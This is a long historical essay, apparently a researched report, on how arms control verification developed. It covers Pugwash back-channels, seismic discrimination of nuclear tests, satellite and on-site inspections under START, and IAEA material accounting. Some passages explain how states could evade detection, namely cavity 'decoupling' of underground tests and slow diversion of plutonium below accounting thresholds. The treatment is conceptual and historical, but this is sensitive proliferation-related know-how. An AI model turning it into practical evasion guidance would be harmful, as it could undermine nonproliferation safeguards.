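Pugwash had no formal membership. A small committee, at first made up of Russell and British, American and Soviet scientists, chose whom to invite, usually on personal recommendation. Participants circulated their papers beforehand and met for three to five days. They came as individuals, and nobody could later attribute a remark to the speaker. The committee set aside small rooms for private conversations and arranged concerts, picnics and walks, where people could say things they would not say in front of a full delegation.

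By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one Pugwash conference. Rotblat and his colleagues liked to say that scientists shared a common language and could put national loyalties aside. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths that Pugwash needed. Delegates argued along national lines throughout, especially during crises, but their belief in a scientific community gave them a reason to come back.

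Western governments were suspicious of Pugwash at first. After a conference in Moscow in late 1960, officials in Washington and London began to see it as a useful way to talk to the Soviet leadership, and people close to government attended more often, including Wiesner, Henry Kissinger and the British scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman. American and Soviet public figures also met at the Dartmouth Conferences from about 1960, and from the mid-1960s Doty led a smaller American group that discussed arms control with Soviet scientists for roughly ten years.

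### Whom did the Soviet delegates serve?

Critics of Pugwash often said its Soviet participants were simply agents of their government. The archives largely support the factual part of this charge. The Party leadership approved the Soviet delegation of 1957, and one of its four members, the translator Vladimir Pavlichenko, monitored the meeting for the KGB. Officials briefed the scientists before they left and questioned them when they returned. In August 1957, on the Party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists signed a statement praising Pugwash and supporting the latest Soviet proposal to halt nuclear tests without inspection. At the Moscow conference of 1960, Soviet delegates again kept to positions the Party had set in advance.

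In a 1982 letter, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, by then in internal exile in the Soviet Union, described the Soviet participants as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". He thought their lack of independence made the discussions much less valuable.

A Western scientist could not treat a Soviet colleague's opinion as independent evidence. But an independent Soviet scientist would have had little access to the Kremlin, whereas Topchiev could report directly to the Central Committee and sometimes to Khrushchev. Soviet participants were less free than Western ones to criticise their government, but they could reach it more easily. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Kraft and Sachse discuss, calls this the "paradox of state strength". Loyal officials were therefore good messengers for getting an argument to Soviet leaders.

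Loyalty could still distort what delegates reported home. Topchiev's report on the first conference mentioned fierce political disagreements without explaining them, and stressed that scientists from different systems could find a common language. Lüscher points out that Topchiev needed to show both that the Soviet side had made no concessions and that further meetings were worthwhile. So the archives are good evidence of who travelled and who approved the trips, but delegates' reports of what they had learned were also attempts to please their superiors.

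Some Western critics thought Pugwash leaned towards Moscow, and its public statements could encourage that view. Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, finds that these statements became sharply critical of the Western alliance over Central Europe. She connects the change with Pugwash's turn towards European issues, which suggests that European scientists' own concerns contributed to it.

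### The sealed stations of 1962

The clearest case of Pugwash contributing a specific technical proposal came during the test ban talks. The American and Soviet governments disagreed about on-site inspections, partly because Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. In September 1962, at the Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested a way to reduce the number of inspections. Each country would accept sealed, automatic seismic stations built by outsiders to reveal any tampering. International staff would collect the records periodically, and inspectors would visit only when the data left real doubt.

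The Soviet signatories included Igor Tamm, a Nobel laureate, and Lev Artsimovich, a leader of Soviet research on nuclear fusion. That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three unmanned stations and two or three inspections a year. The offer followed the proposal so closely that the two were probably connected. The timing does not show who had the idea first on the Soviet side, because Party officials may have let the scientists sign to test an idea the government was already considering. Pugwash did not invent unmanned stations, which an American government panel had recommended in 1959.

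The two governments still disagreed about the number of inspections, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so they did not need the stations. British Pugwash claims that the movement contributed to both this treaty and the NPT. Its claim about the 1963 treaty is hard to assess. The talks may have helped to keep the negotiations going, but the one plan that historians can trace from a conference to a Soviet leader's letter is not in the final agreement.

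The written record may never show whether Pugwash influenced officials. Kraft and Sachse explain that its leaders preferred to do delicate business in person or by telephone, and that the committee's minutes are usually little more than lists of topics. A remark over dinner would probably leave no trace, whether it changed an official's mind or was forgotten. Frank Barnaby, a former executive secretary of Pugwash, judged it more harshly than most insiders did. In *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30*, he counted 36 large conferences and concluded that Pugwash was already fading, with its goal of complete nuclear disarmament "totally unfulfilled".

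### The argument over missile defence

Missile defence was a harder subject because Soviet officials initially objected on principle to the American view. Arms controllers thought a weapon that shoots down missiles could make a first strike more attractive, although most people see such a weapon as purely defensive. A small calculation shows why it could have this effect.

Suppose a country has interceptors that can stop 50 incoming missiles, and its rival has 200 missiles. If the rival attacks first and fires all of them, 150 get through and the defence has achieved little. But if the defended country attacks first and destroys 70 per cent of the rival's missiles, only 60 are left to retaliate, and only 10 of those get through. The defence is therefore far more useful to an attacker than to a victim. The rival will probably respond by building more missiles, so both countries spend more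 and neither is safer.

Two Americans, Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Soviet leaders were not ready to agree to limits on missile defence. That November their armed forces paraded what seemed to be a new interceptor, which Western analysts named Galosh. In 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, to limit defences, he answered that defending people was moral and that offensive weapons should be limited instead.

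The Americans had not settled the question at home either. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a thin missile defence with 17 planned sites, mostly near cities. Local residents protested and scientists testified against it in Congress. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on such matters opposed it. In 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was meant mainly to protect missile silos and survived in the Senate by a single vote.

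The change of purpose split the experts. Wohlstetter supported Safeguard because defending silos helps a country retaliate, which had been his aim since the 1950s. Wiesner and many other scientists opposed it, partly because they doubted it would work and partly because they feared it would grow into a defence of cities. Both sides could argue from the same theory. Evangelista, in his chapter for Kraft and Sachse, uses such disputes to argue that Pugwash was not an epistemic community. Scientists as eminent as Bethe and Teller disagreed about both missile defence and test ban inspections, so governments had no expert consensus to defer to. Adler can answer that a community may contain factions, and he studies a national network rather than Pugwash. But allowing more disagreement within an epistemic community makes the concept less able to explain why governments chose one policy over another.

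In the early 1960s, RAND analysts who studied Soviet military writing found no interest in the technical approach to arms control, but Soviet thinking later changed. Adler cites a series of Soviet articles from 1964 and 1965 that discussed changes in military doctrine, and by 1971 a Soviet strategist, V. V. Larionov, was describing mutual deterrence in terms close to the American ones. On 26 May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended areas with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

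Soviet leaders also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to the private talks, including the American lead in technology and the cost of competing with it. The talks do more to explain why those leaders had come to see limits on defence as sensible to negotiate. Even that change in thinking took eight years from the Udaipur paper, with repeated meetings between people who knew each other, and it began nearly two decades after Hiroshima.

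## How did scientists learn to detect tests and count weapons?

A government gains little from a treaty if it cannot tell whether its rival is complying. By 1972, satellites could photograph missile sites well enough for the United States and the Soviet Union to sign an arms control treaty. Underground nuclear tests are much harder to detect in photographs, and the scientists who tried to detect them from 1958 onwards had to develop much of the science while diplomats were negotiating.

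### Earthquake or explosion?

The demand for a test ban grew out of fear of fallout. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Scientists could detect tests in the air or the sea fairly easily from sound, radio waves and radioactive debris. But on 19 September 1957 the United States set off a small bomb, code-named Rainier, deep inside a Nevada mountain, and no radioactive material escaped. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. A foreign government trying to detect such a test could rely only on the shaking of the ground.

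Explosions and earthquakes both send out several kinds of wave. The fastest, the P-wave, is a pulse of compression that travels through the deep Earth much as sound travels through air. Slower S-waves shake the rock from side to side, and surface waves spread along the ground. Seismologists can locate the source by comparing when the P-wave reaches different stations. They also have to determine whether it was an explosion or an earthquake, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from the Rainier nuclear test.

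In 1958 experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should first move up at some stations and down at others. A clear downward first movement at any station would therefore rule out an explosion. But the waves from a small event often emerge so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

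Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how little the government understood at first about detecting tests. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the Rainier test no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. But that record showed many other signals of about the same size within a day, so only someone who knew when to look could have picked out the one from Rainier.

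### The network planned at Geneva

Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but then agreed to the talks. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four communist countries. The scientists had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier.

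The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of tests in the atmosphere, and thought existing earthquake stations could deal with underground tests. Two American physicists, Richard Latter of RAND and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of events the network could not identify, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

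The conference recommended a network based on Penney's plan, and negotiations for a treaty began on 31 October. That month the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviet side that data from these tests contradicted the Geneva estimates. Underground explosions seemed to produce weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for them. The first movement of the ground was also harder to read. Penney's network would therefore reach its 90 per cent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

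Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the correct number had turned out to be about zero.

### An argument over two formulas

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but in November 1959 their scientists returned to Geneva to discuss it. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to reconstruct the argument. Much of it was about how to convert the yield of a bomb, Y kilotons, into a seismic magnitude, M. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the waves. The American and Soviet formulas were

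M = 3.65 + log Y (American)

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y (Soviet).

The Americans therefore put the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at 3.65, while the Soviets put it at 4.2. The difference mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The American delegation estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet delegation's final estimate was 3,000.

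The two teams got different formulas partly because they used different readings. Seismic waves are weak between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from their source because of how they bend inside the Earth. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out readings from this "shadow zone" as unreliable, which raised the average magnitude. The American statistician John Tukey replied that other statisticians would look at anyone who did this "in a very peculiar way". The two sides also argued over whether the American seismometers met the standard set in 1958.

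Barth found that the scientists divided entirely by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. The records contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American delegation had no instructions to stress disagreement. The data were poor enough that honest experts could read them in the way that suited their governments.

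Later measurements matched neither formula. In those that Richards and Zavales quote, a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada, between the two estimates, and about 4.45 at the main Soviet test site in East Kazakhstan, higher than both. The Soviet scientists had underestimated how easily foreigners could detect tests in the Soviet Union.

### The big hole

Albert Latter, Richard's brother and another RAND physicist, had meanwhile worked out how a government might hide a test. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls and the rock springs back. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could make the waves up to 300 times smaller. That would lower the magnitude by log 300, or about 2.5. By the American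 formula, a 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would look like a one-kiloton one.

The Soviet delegation was outraged that the Americans had spent time inventing ways to cheat. Its leader, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked whether Latter, a known opponent of a test ban, had come to help end testing or to keep it from ending. But Hans Bethe, who strongly supported a ban, presented the theory with Latter, which is good evidence that it was more than a debating tactic. The Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice.

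They had a point, because the volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield, and the tester has to dispose of the rock or salt without attracting attention. In 1962 American engineers began planning a cavity for a test of just 100 tons, at an expected cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started to dig. The United States tested the idea in 1966 by setting off a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a cavity left by an earlier, larger one. The seismic waves were about 70 times smaller than they would have been in solid rock. This confirmed that decoupling could hide a very small test, but a government that made its cavity this way would also have to hide the larger explosion.

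### How Vela Uniform changed seismology

After the Hardtack data arrived, Eisenhower's science adviser asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to improve detection. In March 1959 the panel recommended increasing the number of seismometers at each control post from 10 to 100. It also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, which it thought could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events. It expected decoupling to reduce the apparent yield of a test about tenfold, a much smaller effect than Latter had calculated.

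The panel also said seismology needed far more money, and suggested spending about $18 million a year on research and equipment and another $12 million a year for two years on experimental explosions. Until then, the field had relied on "a handful of dedicated workers, usually with minimal resources", according to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*. Most observatories still lacked properly calibrated instruments at the end of the Second World War.

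In September 1959 the Defense Department started a research programme on test detection, whose seismic part became known as Vela Uniform. Federal spending on seismology rose from about $500,000 in 1957 to almost $30 million in 1961, according to the National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs*. Barth puts the increase in the early 1960s at more than thirtyfold and writes that it turned a small academic discipline into a major enterprise involving universities, industry and the armed forces. By 1970 the total had reached $202 million, but funding then became unreliable. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) shows that the main defence budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979.

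Much of the early money paid for a worldwide network of identical seismographs. The United States had installed 52 by 1962, and *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* puts the peak at about 115 stations in the early 1970s, across most of the non-communist world. American officials presented the network to the host countries as basic science and did not fully disclose its surveillance purpose, according to *Seismograph Diplomacy*. The network did also advance basic science, and the National Academies credit it with a key role in testing the theory of plate tectonics, which holds that the Earth's surface consists of slowly moving plates.

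Some of the results made a test ban look easier to monitor. Seismologists had estimated from records of 1932 and 1936 that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. Better data lowered the estimate to about 40. Seismometers in deep boreholes were also found to be five to ten times as sensitive as those at the surface.

Other results were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in a salt bed in New Mexico. The signals were unexpectedly strong, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected them. But seismologists calculated that the source was 130 kilometres underground, when it was about 350 metres down. Under criteria the Soviet Union had proposed, that error would have classified the explosion as an earthquake and ruled out an inspection.

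### From a partial ban to a complete one

By late 1962 American negotiators had cut their demand from about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union to between eight and ten, but the two governments still could not agree. When talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, the Americans tried once more for a complete ban. They asked for meetings between Frank Press, the only seismologist on their team, and Soviet seismologists, but the Soviets replied that theirs were all away or unavailable. A few days later the negotiators settled for a treaty that bans only the tests each side could already detect from outside the other's territory and does not mention verification.

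The American military chiefs accepted the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty on condition that the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

Seismologists found a much better way to identify explosions just too late for the negotiations. In 1963 researchers reported that most of the earthquakes they had studied produced surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from explosions of similar strength. Seismologists can therefore calculate one magnitude from the waves that travel through the Earth and another from the surface waves. If the surface-wave magnitude is unusually low compared with the other, the event was probably an explosion. Data from Nevada showed an average gap of 0.8 units between earthquakes and explosions, which means that surface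 waves from earthquakes were about six times as large (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3).

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could meet the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though the Geneva network was never built. That network could have detected explosions about ten times smaller than the standard required. Scientific doubt was therefore an obstacle in 1963, but it cannot explain why a complete ban took another three decades.

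The problem of converting magnitudes into yields also came back. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking it. The later formulas that Richards and Zavales quote show how an innocent test could look like a violation:

M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y (Nevada)

M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y (East Kazakhstan).

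Rocks under Nevada weaken seismic waves more than rocks under Kazakhstan do, so a test in Nevada must be much larger to produce the same magnitude. A legal test of 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1, but an analyst who applied the formula for Nevada tests would calculate a yield of more than 450 kilotons.

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Van der Vink and Paine write in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that renegotiating the treaty's verification rules between 1982 and 1990 changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. Better seismology could have corrected much of the error without a visit, but the visits gave both governments measurements they had more reason to trust.

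### The test-ban network today

Work on a complete test ban resumed in 1994. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva could not reach the unanimity they needed, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). Countries began signing it two weeks later. It is still not in force because 44 countries named in the treaty must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

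Its monitoring network works anyway. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes about 300 stations with four kinds of sensor. Seismometers record waves in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, other instruments detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and filters collect radioactive particles and gases. The first three can locate an explosion, but only radioactive material can prove that it was nuclear.

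North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all six. This is good evidence that it reliably detects tests of this kind. If it had only a 60 per cent chance of detecting each one independently, it would have detected all six less than 5 per cent of the time (0.6^6 ≈ 0.047). However, North Korea announced its tests and did not try to muffle them. A small, secret explosion in a cavity would be much harder to detect.

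Inspectors can search the site of a suspicious event only once the treaty is in force, but they already practise for it. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a field exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). The network is short of money, as The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports.

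### Counting launchers from space

American intelligence learned to count Soviet missiles using satellite photographs. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Within about a year, analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far below what many Americans had feared.

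In 1972 the superpowers relied on this ability when they signed the treaty on missile defence and an interim agreement that froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. The Soviet government still refused inspections, so each country monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, which the agreements called "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its forces from them.

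The two countries could limit only what their satellites could count. A missile silo takes months to build and cannot move, so it is easy to spot in satellite photographs, but the photographs could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. The interim agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

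Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country declared where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors to check the declarations and watch the missiles being destroyed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to train its inspectors and escort Soviet ones.

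A factory at Votkinsk in Russia made a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned missile. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and checked vehicles large enough to carry the banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

The START treaty of 1991 applied similar methods to long-range weapons, and New START continued them from 2011. The countries exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and bases, and updated the lists as weapons moved. Inspectors did simple checks such as counting objects and measuring their length. Soft covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design.

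A missile with a registered serial number is also easier to check than an unregistered one. If 10 per cent of the missiles at declared bases are unregistered and an inspector checks 20 at random, the chance of missing every unregistered one is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. A careful cheating state would keep the extra missiles somewhere else, but then a satellite photograph of even one would reveal a violation. The consultants of 1946 had reasoned the same way about uranium mines.

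### How crews cut up the bombers

Toby Ord's story of bombers sawn in half is nearly right. To eliminate a heavy bomber under START, crews had to remove the wings, cut off the tail, and cut the rest of the fuselage in two where the wings had joined it, leaving five pieces. They had to cut the tail and fuselage away from assembly joints so that nobody could bolt the aircraft back together.

The United States did most of this at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, where it eliminated 365 B-52s. Crews stripped out the useful parts, then dropped a steel blade of about six tonnes from a crane onto each aircraft. They left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Soviet, and later Russian, satellites could photograph them.

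The idea is older than Ord's version suggests. The naval treaty of 1922 already required owners scrapping a battleship to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. In 1974 the superpowers agreed on procedures for destroying old missile silos in ways that satellites could check. The negotiators of 1991 added a precise set of cuts for a particular kind of aircraft. The story is still a fair example of a simple, cheap solution that appeared long after 1945, but much of the delay came from waiting for satellites and for governments willing to reduce their forces.

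### How good is the record?

Baker reviewed the known violations of these treaties and found that the strongest verification systems had no known major failures. These systems are the present monitoring network for test bans, and the inspections and data exchanges for American and Russian weapons under the 1987 treaty, START and New START.

Few governments have put these systems to a serious test, however. Neither superpower is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed. The only accusation of serious secret cheating under the three inspected treaties came in 2014, when the United States said Russia had tested a missile that the 1987 treaty banned. American intelligence detected it, mostly by its own means, but one success is weak evidence of how often such cheating would escape detection, because a system that caught only half of all violations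 would still have an even chance of catching the first.

The record also leaves out any violation that nobody discovered. In 1979, before the present monitoring network existed, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that may have been a secret nuclear test. Experts still disagree. Baker offers reasons to think large secrets are rare. A government that wants its weapons to deter others has to let them know the weapons exist, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons apply better to a whole nuclear arsenal than to a few extra missiles or one small test.

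The systems may also have deterred violations, in which case a short list of them is a sign of success. But governments may have complied because they did not want more weapons anyway, and the record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What remains after New START

Inspections under New START stopped before the treaty ended. The United States and Russia paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia formally halted them in August 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though both governments said they would keep to its limits. The United States had already ended the 1987 treaty in 2019, after the dispute over the Russian missile.

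New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" and said they would need lengthy work by experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

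China's arsenal would complicate a new treaty. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, so it has little reason to accept a limit, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out. It also has no experience with the inspections that Americans and Russians carried out at each other's missile bases for three decades.

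Satellites still photograph silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, and the test-ban network still operates. But the United States and Russia no longer exchange data on their long-range weapons, and neither can send inspectors to count the warheads on the other's missiles. The last inspections took place in early 2020, so under a new treaty the two countries would have to use inspectors who have not done the work for more than six years or train new ones.

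## How did the IAEA learn to inspect?

American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles, which are large and fairly few, whereas IAEA inspectors have to track uranium and plutonium, often as powder, liquid or gas, in plants that their owners are entitled to run. The agency opened in 1957 with broad formal powers, but it carried out no inspections until 1962 and began seriously searching for secret plants only in the 1990s, after missing a very large programme in Iraq.

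### An agency without inspectors

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency. The proposal's main purpose, David Fischer recalls in *Looking back*, was to shrink American and Soviet stocks of fissile material until neither country had enough for a knock-out surprise attack. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there for more than twenty years, counts four main tasks in the proposal. By 1957 none of them looked likely to be carried out soon. Röhrlich adds that Eisenhower also wanted to draw public attention away from the military uses of the atom.

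Under the more modest bargain that survived, countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology and accept checks that they were not using it for weapons. The agency's statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only where a government has agreed to safeguards, and at first almost none had. The agency's first programme provided for eight professional staff in a safeguards division and four in an inspection unit, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed doing without a safeguards division for the time being. The board rejected this by 17 votes to 6, and a Canadian physicist, Roger Smith, became the division's director and first member.

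Many developing countries suspected that the great powers would use inspections to limit their access to nuclear technology, as the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace* explains. The Soviet Union was hostile to inspections for a different reason. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom, the atomic energy body of six Western European countries, inspect its own members' plants. This kept the IAEA out of West Germany, whose nuclear industry worried Moscow most.

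Canada and Japan broke the deadlock with a small test case. Canada supplied three tons of uranium for a Japanese research reactor at a price of one dollar, and Japan asked the agency to safeguard it. The board approved rules for this one reactor in January 1959, after several days of argument.

### Rules for single plants

The IAEA's first general rules, from January 1961, covered reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research reactors. A government could reject any inspector, choose the inspector's route and send officials along. It also had to be given at least a week's notice of a routine visit, which was long enough to tidy the site but probably not to replace missing fuel. In 1962 the agency carried out its first inspection, at a research reactor in Norway that produced almost no power.

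In June 1963 the Soviet ambassador surprised the IAEA's board by saying that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the Soviet position changed mainly because of concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. The Soviet Union had also helped China towards a bomb and then fallen out with it.

With both superpowers in favour, the board adopted wider rules in 1965 that covered reactors of any size. It extended them in 1966 to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to fuel factories. By June 1970 it had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors. Spending on safeguards rose from $354,000 in 1965 to $1.27 million in 1970.

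These agreements usually applied only to particular plants and shipments. A country could accept inspectors at one reactor and legally run another without them. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that the IAEA had never inspected.

### Rules for whole countries

The NPT closed this gap for its members by requiring those without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards. The legal basis was a clause in the IAEA's statute that let countries invite the agency to inspect their own plants. American diplomats had persuaded Thailand's delegation to propose the clause in 1956. Fischer recalls in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that most delegates considered it naive, because they thought no nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards on itself.

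A committee of 48 countries worked out the new rules between June 1970 and March 1971. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries worried about cost and commercial secrets, and they won tight limits on inspections. Routine inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside plants that the government had declared, and the rules lowered the maximum number of visits. Governments could also withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine engines.

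Even then, Euratom's members wanted Euratom inspectors to do the work while the IAEA made spot checks. The IAEA insisted on reaching its own conclusions. Its agreements with Euratom and Japan took effect only in 1977, nine years after the NPT opened for signature. The IAEA's board had expected costs to rise sharply and had cut the share that poorer members had to pay.

### Balancing the books

The rules of 1971 relied mainly on accounting. Inspectors divide a plant into areas, check what goes in and out of each, and calculate

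material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 590 kg at the end. It cannot account for 10 kg. Somebody may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

Inspectors at a power station can account for the fuel mostly by counting it, because it comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers. Accounting is harder at plants that dissolve, mix or grind the material, where inspectors have to rely on measurements. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the agency treats as enough for a first bomb.

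Suppose the standard error of an annual balance, meaning the typical size of the mistake, is 80 kg, and inspectors accept one false alarm in every twenty balances. They then have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kg. If somebody steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

More frequent checks make a theft easier to detect. If the plant accounts for its plutonium every week, only about 154 kg passes through between checks, and an error of 1 per cent is about 1.5 kg, so a theft of 8 kg in one week would stand out. Frequent checks can also reveal a theft sooner, which matters because a government that had prepared everything else might need only weeks to turn separated plutonium into a weapon.

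But a patient thief could take 150 grams a week and have almost 8 kg by the end of the year. Adding up the weekly results would reveal the theft only if the errors were small and random. Fifty-two random errors of 1.5 kg would partly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 11 kg, but an instrument that always read 1 per cent low would make the yearly total wrong by 80 kg. Operators also cannot easily stop a large plant every week to measure what is in its tanks and pipes.

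For this reason inspectors also use seals and cameras. If they measure a container of plutonium once and seal it, an intact seal later shows that nobody has opened it, and they need not measure the contents again. Cameras can show whether anyone has moved fuel between visits or used a door that should stay shut. Neither method depends on weighing material to within a fraction of a per cent. A thief has to get past the cameras as well as falsify the accounts.

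In 1967 the agency tested its methods at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York. Ten inspectors followed ten tons of used uranium fuel through the plant, and less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for. That was a good result, but the same share of 8,000 kg of plutonium would be 24 kg, enough for three bombs.

### Methods from a weapons laboratory

Much of the knowledge the IAEA needed existed before the agency did. Industrial chemists already compared what entered a factory with what left it, and in 1945 the Franck Report proposed keeping exact accounts of every pound of uranium. The IAEA's new problem was to do this accounting quickly, in plants run by others who might be lying.

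Measuring nuclear material usually meant removing a sample and analysing it in a laboratory, which took time and destroyed the sample. George Robert "Bob" Keepin, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, spent two years at the IAEA in the mid-1960s and came back convinced that inspectors needed something faster. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he started a programme there in 1966 to develop instruments that could measure material without opening its container.

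One such method relies on some plutonium atoms splitting spontaneously and releasing two or more neutrons at almost the same moment. Because most stray neutrons arrive singly, a detector around a sealed can counts the neutrons that arrive together, which gives the amount of the isotope that splits most often. The energies of the can's gamma rays show what fraction of the plutonium is that isotope. Inspectors can combine the two measurements to estimate the total amount of plutonium in the can.

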